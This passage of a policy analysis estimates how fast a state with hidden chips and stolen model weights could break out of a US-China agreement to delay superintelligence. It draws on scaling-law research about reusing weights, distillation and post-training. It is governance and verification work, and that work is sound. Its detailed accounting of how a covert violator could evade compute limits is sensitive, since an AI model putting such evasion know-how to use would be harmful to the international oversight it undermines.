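In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which recommends a plan for avoiding such a race. It is written as a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan accepts that superintelligence will come but slows its development so that the world is ready. Four of the six authors named in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* had also worked on *AI 2027*.

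Under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep training better models there, up to a capability ceiling that rises for both countries at the same time. A government that wanted to cheat would have to use chips the inspectors missed.

*Additional Research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The discussion under the paper gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for the chance of detection.

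One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is higher, at 660,000 H100e. Inspectors might find many of those chips, but half a million is not an especially pessimistic assumption for 2029.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes that the inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. With the other 1.5 percent, a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" before its AI could improve itself rapidly enough to give its owner a decisive advantage.

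In a comment under *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team gives its best guess as a 10 percent chance that a covert project would produce an AI better than top human experts at practically every mental task, undetected, before 2040. Such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The team member also puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by 2040 at around 50 percent.

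Neither the decade nor the 10 percent comes with an estimate of how much stolen weights would change it. The plan makes theft after the agreement difficult, because new models run in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying the weights over the network would take decades. The most important theft would therefore happen before the agreement starts.

In the discussion under *Additional Research for Plan A*, one of the authors writes that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated an AI company's coding work. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before that. A state that had stolen a more advanced model just before the deal would start closer to that level of automation, even if everyone else stopped before reaching it.

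Dean's figures for *AI 2027* can be used to roughly check the decade. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses about 4 × 10^28 FLOP to train Agent-2 and its two successors, and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. Its total compute for 2027, including experiments, generating training data and serving customers, is 1.15 × 10^29 FLOP. The table shows how many years a covert project would need to perform as many operations at the 30 percent utilisation Dean assumes for the company's total.

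| Covert project's chips, H100e | Training only | Training only, with Agent-2 stolen | OpenBrain's total for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 8.5 years | 4.2 years | 24 years |
| 1.5 million | 2.8 years | 1.4 years | 8 years |
| 3 million | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 4 years |

The last row is 1.5 percent of 200 million, the share to which Alexander's estimate of a decade applies. A decade looks long for a project of that size, even if it has to repeat everything OpenBrain does in 2027. The estimate is plausible only if the project's training methods improve much more slowly than OpenBrain's. That could well happen, since OpenBrain's AI researchers invent many of its methods during the year, and a covert project would have far fewer chips for experiments.

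In Dean's forecast, Agent-2's successors come from further training of the same model, so stealing it halves the training time. The theft would save the smallest project more than four years and the largest about eight months.

*Additional Research for Plan A* reports that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty". They think further work could greatly improve the analysis.

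### Whether leaked algorithms matter more than chips

Some readers thought the plan focused on the wrong resource. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that controls on large data centres might not be enough while researchers could publish freely. The reader thought somebody would probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and a covert project could then read about it. This reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods.

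Plan A also assumes that algorithms spread and chips don't, but it draws a different conclusion. It holds back research into better algorithms and lets computing power grow instead, so that most of the progress comes from something a covert project can't copy. A fixed number of hidden chips then becomes a smaller share of the world's total every year, whereas better algorithms would let each hidden chip do more work.

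One author also argued against secrecy, because the public needs to know about AI research to judge its risks. Another participant pointed out that if the US and Chinese governments both supervised the secrecy, each would learn of any very efficient algorithm. Each could then run a superintelligence without the other's knowledge, and the agreement would depend on trust. The critic accepted that this would be very bad but still valued the delay.

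The critic is right about the size of the effect. The paper's estimate of hidden compute runs from 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's total, a 14-fold range. If efficiency triples each year, a covert project that keeps up with new methods gains 14-fold in about two and a half years. A leak could therefore matter as much as the whole uncertainty about the chips. Leaks are also hard to prevent. RAND notes that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and staff memories.

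The best defense of the plan is that algorithmic progress depends on scale. One reader estimated that around 90 percent of it requires large amounts of compute. If so, a small project could read about a new method and gain little from it. A member of the team also thinks a sudden breakthrough at far below frontier compute is unlikely, because people have long looked for one without success. Neither argument rules out a theft of weights, which would give a small project the product of a large training run.

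Another question in the same exchange was what would stop a covert project from developing the banned algorithms itself. The ban would slow the project only as far as it relied on other people's research. Another participant preferred to let algorithms improve and severely restrict the chip supply, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A covert project would then have fewer chips to divert, but any it kept would be a larger share of the world's total.

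### A target of two to three years

The AI Futures Project asks how long a covert project would take under a given agreement. A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, instead starts with a chosen breakout time, as the negotiators did with Iran. Its author wants governments to adjust the permitted models and chips until they reach that time.

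The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years for a skilled and well-funded violator. The danger threshold is an AI that can either improve itself without human help or help carry out biological attacks. The target is longer than the one-year breakout time for Iran because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. The author wants to be confident of at least one year in practice, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

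This target rules out some existing models. The author believes self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, and suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Destruction can push a violator back only as far as the best open-weight model, which the author puts six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding this lag to the one to two years gives 18 to 32 months, so the lower estimate falls short of the two-year minimum. Chip restrictions would have to make up the difference by making a violator slower than today's companies.

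The supervising authority would change the limits in response to events. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, it might order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and make the next one down the new maximum. If someone released an open-weight model above the permitted level, nobody could take it back, so the authority would cut the number of chips each party may hold.

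The estimate of breakout time starts from the models that the agreement permits, so a theft would shorten that time only if the thief took something better, such as a copy of a model that its owner was supposed to have destroyed.

### Trading a weaker model for more chips

Governments could choose different combinations of models and chips to reach the same breakout time. As an illustration, the author suggests that permitting GPT-6 with a limit of N chips may be about as safe as permitting only the weaker Fable 5.0 with 2N. The breakout formula can test this. Let E_1 be the effective compute of the stronger model and E_2 that of the weaker one. For the same threshold and training methods, the two breakout times are equal when:

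N_2 / N_1 = (E_D − E_2) / (E_D − E_1)

The number of chips can double only if the weaker model leaves twice as much work to do. The table assumes that the weaker model has half the effective compute of the stronger one, and it uses the threshold of 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the other assumptions from the earlier worked example. It shows how many chips would give a violator starting from the stronger model a two-year breakout, and how many more would be safe if the violator started from the weaker one.

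| Stronger model as a share of the threshold | Chips for a two-year breakout, H100e | Extra chips with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 583,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 535,000 | 6% |
| 50% | 297,000 | 50% |
| 67% | 198,000 | 100% |
| 90% | 59,000 | 450% |

The trade of N for 2N holds only when the stronger model has two thirds of the threshold's effective compute. Destroying the stronger model allows very few extra chips if the threshold is further away, and many more if it is closer.

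The author's own timeline doesn't fit the two-thirds case. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a threshold one to two years away requires 15 to 225 times the effective compute of the stronger model. Halving the permitted model's effective compute would then justify less than 4 percent more chips.

The claim could still hold if GPT-6 made a violator's research twice as fast as Fable 5.0 would. The author believes that stronger models speed up the development of their successors, but gives no evidence of a twofold difference between these two models. Without such evidence, limiting chips looks more reliable than destroying weights, because the proportional effect of chip limits doesn't depend on the threshold.

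The proposal mentions a maximum number of chips for any one entity, but a government that broke the agreement could combine the chips of all its companies, so the limit would have to apply to each country's combined total. Keeping China's total below 535,000 H100e would mean removing about 85 percent of the 3.6 million it has, excluding rented chips.

The same table shows how much time a stolen copy of a destroyed model would save. If the parties destroyed a model at 67 percent of the threshold and doubled the permitted chips to compensate, a violator that had stolen the model beforehand would break out in one year instead of two. If the destroyed model were at only 10 percent of the threshold, the stolen copy would save about five weeks.

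### The four estimates compared

Only the example with two rivals gives a breakout time both with and without the stolen weights, and its author assumed the difference. The other three give no separate figure for how many months a theft would take off the breakout time.

| Estimate | Violator's compute | Published result | Published effect of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with two rivals (2024) | A fifth of the leader's | 40 months with the weights, 58 without | 18 months saved, by assumption |
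| *AI 2027* | About 5% of the world's, in one zone | No breakout time; China starts six months behind | Faster research, but no figure in months |
| AI Futures Project | 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's | More than ten years with 1.5% | No separate figure |
| Proposal of September 2026 | A limit still to be chosen | Target of two to three years | No separate figure |

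## Whether the saved compute carries over to a stronger model

The breakout formula subtracts the stolen model's effective compute from the danger threshold, as if the thief could pick up the training where the developer left off. Engineers do build new models on old weights, but how much of the old compute they recover varies widely. Let r be the share of the stolen model's effective compute that counts towards the stronger one:

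T = (E_D − r × E_S) / R

The calculations so far assumed that r is 1. To measure r, researchers can train a stronger model once from scratch and once from an old model's weights, then divide the compute saved by the compute used to train the old model. If the stronger model takes 10 units of compute from scratch and 9.5 from weights that took 1 unit to train, r is 0.5.

The table applies this to the worked example, in which a state with 500,000 H100e steals a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

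| Share reused | Time saved | Threshold at 5 × 10^27 | Threshold at 10^27 | Threshold at 5.5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 868 days | 174 days | 95 days |
| 50% | 43 days (1.4 months) | 825 days | 130 days | 52 days |
| 100% | 87 days (2.9 months) | 781 days | 87 days | 9 days |

A large error in r changes the breakout time by at most a tenth if the threshold is far above the stolen model, but the same error is the difference between nine days and three months if the threshold is only slightly above it. Once the model has reached the threshold, r has no effect on the breakout time.

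The error amounts to more time when a project has fewer chips. With 290,000 H100e, full reuse saves five months and half reuse saves two and a half. The covert project with 500,000 H100e that stole Agent-2 would need 6.4 years instead of 4.2 if only half of Agent-2's training compute carried over.

### Training the same model for longer

The simplest way to build on stolen weights is continued pretraining, in which the thief trains the model on more text without changing its size. This works only up to a point, because a model with a fixed number of weights can learn only so much. The formula loss = a / N^α + b / D^β, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, roughly estimates this limit. Extra tokens shrink only the second term, while a fresh run could also use more weights to shrink the first. The table gives the compute needed in multiples of what the stolen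 model took to train, assuming that both exponents are 0.3 and that the developer divided its compute optimally between weights and tokens.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the stolen model | From scratch | Continuing the stolen model | Share reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 92% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 66% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.6 | None |

Continuing to train the stolen model saves almost all the compute if the threshold is close. If the threshold is a little over four times the stolen model's level, continuing saves nothing, and beyond that the thief would do better to start again with a larger model. The calculation assumes that the thief has enough new text of the same quality and that the stolen weights are no harder to improve than any others. Experiments cast doubt on the second assumption.

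Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained over 450 models to see how well a second stage of training builds on the first. Their base models had between 15 million and a billion weights. They trained each on D_1 tokens of web text, then on D_2 tokens of something else, such as computer code or mathematics. One formula fitted the results better than the alternatives they tried:

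loss = A / (D_1^α1 × D_2^(α2 − α3 × log D_1)) + E

Here A and E are constants, unrelated to efficiency and effective compute. A longer first stage (a larger D_1) gives the model a better start but reduces the exponent on D_2, so each further token helps less. Liew and Kato also found that models with a long first stage had larger gradients, which training uses to update the weights. They take this as a sign that such weights are unusually sensitive and therefore harder to improve.

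Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which extra pretraining made a model worse after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse on an instruction-following test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion, so the second half of its pretraining had brought no net benefit.

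To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and it can overwrite what the model learned before. Smaller changes to the weights do less damage but also limit what the model can learn.

A frontier model is probably less vulnerable because it is trained on fewer tokens per weight. OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight when the problem appeared, and Springer and colleagues found no such effect in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens has a ratio below 40. The risk is greater for small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

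### Making the model larger

A thief with a distant threshold needs a model with more weights than the one it stole. It can add weights by model growth, which means copying or widening the model's layers and then training the result. Liew and Kato doubled a model with 500 million weights by stacking a second copy of its layers on the first. After a short second stage of training, the enlarged model was better than a fresh model of the same size trained on the same number of new tokens. With more tokens, the fresh model caught up, at which point r was zero, and then overtook the enlarged model.

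Their formula also implies that a heavily trained base should eventually give a worse result than a lightly trained one. To check this, they trained an enlarged version of their smallest model on up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but random variation between runs hid any difference. They didn't see the effect in a larger model either, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, had more success. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many parallel parts called experts and a small router picks a few of them for each token. They took versions of a 3-billion-weight model from 12 points in its training, doubled the size of each, and trained each with another 3 × 10^20 FLOP. A model of the larger size trained from scratch with only that amount averaged 38.8 percent on a set of standard tests. The model grown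 from the earliest version averaged 42.1 percent, and the one grown from the second-latest averaged 49 percent.

For a thief, it is more useful to compare models at equal total compute, including the compute spent on the original model. By that measure, the enlarged models did about as well as a model trained from scratch, and sometimes slightly better, so r was close to 100 percent. Only models enlarged very late, with little compute left for further training, did worse. Wang and colleagues advise spending at least the same order of magnitude of compute on the enlarged model as on the original. A thief whose threshold is ten times the stolen model's level would easily spend that much.

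They also grew a model from 17 billion weights to 70 billion, over a trillion tokens in all. It averaged 64.2 percent, 6.2 points more than a 70-billion-weight model trained from scratch with only the additional compute. This test is less informative, because the model trained from scratch had much less compute in total and finished slightly below the original 17-billion-weight model. The result confirms that the original compute helped, but it doesn't show that all of it carried over.

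The way the two groups copied layers may partly explain why they disagree. In a well-trained model, weights tend to get larger from the early layers to the late ones. Wang and colleagues found that stacking a second copy on top of the first breaks this pattern, because small early-layer weights then follow large late-layer ones, and training has to correct this. Duplicating each layer in place kept the pattern and gave better results. However, Liew and Kato also saw diminishing returns when they widened layers instead of stacking them, so the copying method can't fully explain the disagreement.

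Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of further pretraining levelled off near the end of the original run, when developers gradually make smaller changes to the weights. Stolen models will usually have been through this stage. All these models are also tiny by frontier standards. The one with 17 billion weights took 7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about 1/5,000 of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used for the model with 400 billion weights.

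### From a dense model to a mixture of experts

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Developers can "upcycle" one into a mixture of experts by copying part of each layer several times and adding a router. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) reports that the share of the dense model's training compute that carries over is often very low.

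Liew and colleagues upcycled dense models with up to a billion weights by giving each one eight experts, two of them active at a time. They fitted separate formulas to upcycled models and to models trained from scratch. The upcycled model starts ahead, but the model trained from scratch catches up because it gains more from additional data. By their constants, doubling the training tokens cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by about 11 percent in a model trained from scratch, but by less than 5 percent in an upcycled one.

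With a billion-weight dense model, the fresh model caught up with the upcycled one after about 4 billion tokens. A model trained on 4 billion tokens before upcycling and another 4 billion afterward was no better than a fresh one trained on 4 billion, so r was zero. According to the paper's formula, the catch-up point comes even earlier for larger models. Frontier training runs use trillions of tokens, so if the formula held at that scale, upcycling a stolen frontier model would save no compute in a long training run.

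Earlier experiments make that extrapolation doubtful. Liew and colleagues report that Komatsuzaki's team, which introduced the method, found a much larger saving. They illustrate that result with a model upcycled after 2 trillion dense tokens and trained on another 0.4 trillion. It matches a fresh model trained on 2.4 trillion, so the dense training counts in full, at least when measured in tokens. Another team, led by Muennighoff, found that a fresh model caught up using fewer tokens than the dense model had been trained on. Liew and colleagues think differences in model size and the amount of earlier training explain the conflict.

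Developers still upcycle models, but they no longer only copy the weights. *Marco-MoE* (2026) explains that identical experts receive identical corrections at first, which makes it hard for them to specialise. Its developers therefore reset some of the copied weights to random values, and they report that upcycling sped up their pretraining considerably. *EMO* (2026) adds experts in several stages because creating many at once is inefficient. Resetting weights discards part of the old model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all its compute carries over.

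### The stolen model as a teacher

A thief can also use the stolen model as a teacher to train a new model of any design. In this process, called distillation, the new model can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the single next token used in ordinary pretraining. Someone who has the weights can get all these probabilities, whereas a customer of a public service mostly sees finished text.

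The teacher's predictions take little compute. Predicting a token takes a third as much compute as training the same model on it, so a teacher half the student's size adds about 17 percent to the compute of the training run, and one a tenth of the student's size adds about 3 percent.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) measured how much a student model gains from distillation, using teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. If the teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. With more compute than that, ordinary training matched distillation and eventually did better. If the teacher had to be trained as well, distillation never beat ordinary training. A thief is in the more favourable of these two cases, because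 someone else has already trained the teacher.

The advantage fades because the student learns to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes. In Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a student with unlimited size and data ends up at the teacher's level, not above it. Students did sometimes outperform their teachers in the experiments, but the thief in the worked example wants a model with ten times the teacher's effective compute. It could learn from the teacher early in the run and from ordinary text later. (Combining both signals on every token seems to add little. Busbridge and colleagues found that the best mixture did about as well as the teacher's predictions alone.)

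So far the corrections make the head start smaller. A teacher that writes training problems or scores another model's answers could make it larger, because it might improve the thief's methods instead of saving a fixed amount of work. If its help multiplies the thief's efficiency by g throughout the run, the breakout time falls from E_D / R to E_D / (g × R). This saves more than the stolen model's own training compute when:

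g > 1 / (1 − E_S / E_D)

If the threshold is ten times the stolen model's level, using the model as a teacher saves more time than reusing all of its compute once g exceeds 1.11. A 25 percent gain in efficiency would cut the breakout time by 174 days, from 868 to 694, which is twice the saving from full reuse. If the threshold were only twice the model's level, the teacher would have to double the thief's efficiency to match full reuse. A thief that also built on the weights could combine the two savings.

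Generating the data would take little compute. A model with 400 billion weights needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, less than 0.2% of the stolen model's effective compute in the example. It is much less certain that g exceeds 1 over a long run. Developers reported large savings when they trained older Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's answers, but those savings came from catching up with a better model. A thief trying to train a model stronger than the stolen one needs problems that the stolen model can't yet solve, and a way to tell whether the answers are right. Checking answers is easier in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do much of it, than in most other subjects.

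If the threshold is within about twice the stolen model's compute, it is reasonable to count most of that compute, since the thief can continue training the model. If the threshold is much higher, the evidence on enlarged models supports counting anywhere from none to all of it. The stolen model's compute is then only a small part of the total, and using the model as a teacher to make training more efficient could easily matter more.

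### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The breakout formula also assumes that a better method multiplies the value of each FLOP by the same factor in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT, tests this with ablations that undo a decade of improvements. It starts with a small Transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, and replaces one modern component at a time with an older version. It then measures how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss.

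Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small runs, far short of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure.

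The researchers then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights to see whether the gains changed with size. A Transformer with modern components kept about the same advantage over one with older components across these sizes. Its advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. By extrapolation, the researchers estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount of compute they take as typical of 2023.

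They found one other gain that depends on scale, which came from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between weights and tokens, and estimated it at 3.7-fold. Changes that work equally well at any size contribute a further 2.6-fold, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of that total.

This makes efficiency a function of compute. If one method's loss falls more steeply with compute than another's, its advantage takes the form:

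f(C) = k × C^g

Here g is the exponent for how the gain grows with compute, not the teacher's multiplier, and it is zero when the gain is the same at every scale. According to the paper, the advantage of modern models over LSTMs grows 63 percent a year when compute grows about fourfold a year, which implies a g of roughly 0.35. At that value, a run with a hundredth of the compute would get a fifth of the gain.

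The choice of reference method also matters, but only when gains depend on scale. The models that improve by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM have a steady advantage of about twofold over a dense Transformer. An analyst who estimates A for a thief should therefore use a reference close to the methods the thief already has. Otherwise, the estimate may include progress that came only from larger runs.

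### How well the finding holds up

Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect in their data and found almost none. When they let the exponents in their formula change over time, the changes were very small. A version in which these changes were the only form of progress predicted new models about as badly as one with no progress at all. But their models came from a period in which training runs grew every year. A formula based on the year of publication can therefore easily attribute a gain from size to the passage of time, a problem that controlled experiments avoid.

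The MIT researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their own experiments. They extrapolate from models with at most 29 million weights, and the effect of small errors in the measured slopes grows with the distance extrapolated. But when they varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, since far fewer people have tried to scale LSTMs than Transformers. Some earlier studies found that architecture hardly affects the slope, while one on speech found a steeper slope for Transformers.

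The experiments also leave out training data. The researchers cite a September 2026 podcast discussion by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, as a sign that new datasets could have a larger impact. If so, the history of architectures is a poor guide to recent gains. The study stops at methods from 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training.

Both of the scale-dependent changes are now standard, so a thief wouldn't have to steal them. The finding matters for breakout time if leading developers have since discovered other methods that work best in very large runs. That is plausible but unproven, and most of the components in the ablations showed no such effect.

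### A large developer's methods on a small chip stock

Suppose a developer has a method that doubled the efficiency of a training run with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage grows with compute to the power of 0.35. A thief with 10,000 H100e at 40 percent utilisation can perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in half a year, about an eighth of that run. At this size the method gives almost no gain, and in a still smaller run it would be worse than the method it replaced.

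The stolen weights avoid this problem because the developer has already completed the large run, and the finished model keeps everything the method contributed, however few chips the thief has. A thief with few chips should therefore value weights more, relative to the recipe, than the calculations with a constant A imply. For a state with millions of chips, the correction hardly matters, because its own runs are large enough to benefit from the method.

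The gain depends on the total compute in a run, not on the number of chips, so a thief with fewer chips could still get it by training for longer. With 10,000 H100e, however, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about four years. The thief would also have to start the run without testing the method at full scale, and the method might appear not to work in small tests. The MIT researchers expect developers to have the same trouble finding such methods, and conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably.

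The 88 percent from the experiments supports the reader of Plan A who guessed that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress needs large amounts of compute. The close match is partly luck, since the experiments cover only a few past changes. Still, if both figures are roughly right, a cap on training would hold back a covert project's methods as well as its models, and the best weights from before the cap would stay hard to replace for longer.

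None of these experiments tests a short training run that starts from the weights of a very large model, which is the case that matters most to a thief with little compute. If the large model's advantages persist during further training, the thief gets the benefit of scale without training at that scale. If they depend on continuing to train at the original scale, the thief can use the stolen model but will struggle to improve it.

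## What one number leaves out: post-training, inference and research help

A thief with too few chips for a large training run can still get more out of a stolen model by post-training it, connecting it to tools, letting it reason longer on each task, or using it for AI research. An effective compute figure based on pretraining doesn't count any of these gains. Some of these methods could take a stolen model past the danger threshold when, by the breakout formula, the thief would still need two more years of training.

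### Gains after pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers make it useful through post-training, increasingly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, such as a programming exercise. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers may be able to give the model tools without further training. When the model writes a search query or a piece of code, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is working from.

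In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed measuring such gains by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a search tool raises a model's score from 40 to 55 percent, and a model without the tool would need five times the training compute to score 55, the gain is fivefold. They reviewed published results and found that most techniques gave a gain of more than fivefold on the relevant benchmark, and some more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

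The stolen model in the worked example has 5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, and the threshold is 5 × 10^27. A 20-fold gain would put the model at the equivalent of 10^28, twice the threshold, with no further pretraining. But a gain on one benchmark may not appear on another, and gains from several techniques don't simply multiply. Current models already have many of the 2023 techniques built in, so a thief can't count on getting the same gains again.

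The 1 percent figure is also out of date. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. If pretraining took most of the 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP estimated for the experimental version of V3.2, post-training took more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

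Researchers disagree about how much further reinforcement learning can improve models. Epoch AI's newsletter article *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines an estimate by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, based on two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. The article treats the estimate as uncertain because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. It adds that better algorithms can make the curve steeper, and cites a study of much smaller runs in which one algorithm's scores rose more than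 twice as fast as another's.

### Stealing a base model or a finished one

Post-training now takes so much compute that a thief's head start depends on the stage at which they copy the weights. A thief who copies a base model gets the benefit of pretraining but still has to do the reinforcement learning. The table shows how long that would take for the model in the worked example, at 40 percent utilisation, if the developer's post-training used either 10 percent or 100 percent as much compute as pretraining.

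| Thief's chips, H100e | Post-training at 10% of pretraining | Post-training equal to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 4 years | 40 years |

A state with half a million chips could turn a stolen base model into a finished one in a few days or weeks, but a thief with a thousand chips could use a stolen model for tasks that need heavy reinforcement learning only if it was already finished. Post-training would probably take longer than these estimates, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts, and chips reach lower utilisation when generating text than when pretraining. A thief would also need the training tasks and the software that scores the answers, neither of which is in the weights.

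A party that respected MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training could not do any of this, since even the lower-compute version in the table takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 500 times the cap. The cap would restrict the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed much less, because better prompts and most tools use no training compute. It would also make models finished before an agreement more valuable, because they have already had reinforcement learning that nobody could lawfully repeat.

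Even a finished model is only part of the product its developer sells. The weights don't include the software that runs the model's commands, manages its memory and divides up long tasks, so the thief would have to write its own or use freely available software. Test scores that depend on the developer's software may therefore overstate what the thief has gained.

### Ord's case that weights matter less

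Developers can also improve performance by spending more compute on each task, usually by letting the model write out more steps of reasoning before it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued in March 2025 that this could make weights less worth stealing. He presented it as one possible future, and the argument runs as follows:

- Pretraining compute levels off at around the scale of GPT-4, and new capability comes mainly from inference.
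- A thief avoids only the cost of training, so the theft is worth no more than the cost of training a GPT-4-level model.
- That cost falls about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve.
- The thief still has to pay for inference, and if it used the model on anything like the scale of today's leading models, inference would cost much more than the training it avoided.

The assumption about pretraining looks weakest. Ord relied on reports from unnamed lab employees that further scaling had brought only modest gains, and he said it was unclear whether growth had stopped or just slowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still put growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, although post-training may now account for part of that growth.

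Inference compute can also end up in the weights, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Ord discusses this as a separate scenario, using the example of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure consulted the network thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, so that it played better without searching, and repeated the cycle. Anyone who copied the final network would have got the benefit of all those searches without running them.

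Reinforcement learning on language models works in a similar way. The developer runs millions of attempts, and training stores in the weights what the successful ones had in common. Ord's argument therefore applies only to compute that a user needs again for every task. A thief who stole the weights of DeepSeek's or xAI's models would get the benefit of the compute those companies used for reinforcement learning.

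The compute needed to run a stolen model doesn't reduce what the theft saves, because a state that had trained an equal model itself would need the same compute to run it. In the worked example, the theft saves the state 87 days of work by all its chips. If the state then used every chip to run the model, within three months it would have spent more chip time on inference than the theft saved. Ord is right that inference can dominate total compute use, but this only makes the saving a smaller share of the total.

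### Trading inference for training

Ord suggests a rule of thumb for converting inference into training compute. If "orders of magnitude" means the number of tenfold increases, then:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The studies he cites estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude of pretraining compute. In the worked example, the threshold is ten times the stolen model's level. If a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, the thief would need 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 orders of magnitude more inference to reach the threshold, or about 27 times the usual compute per task. The range in the cited studies gives 10 to 100 times. If the threshold were only twice the stolen model's level, 2.7 times would be enough.

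So for a task on which the rule holds, the thief could perform at the threshold as soon as it got the model running, even though by the breakout formula it would need 781 days of training. But each task would take 27 times the compute, so the thief could run only a twenty-seventh as many at once. Whether that counts as crossing the threshold depends on the danger. A thief who wants to answer one hard technical question could easily have enough compute, while one who wants to automate a large research programme might not.

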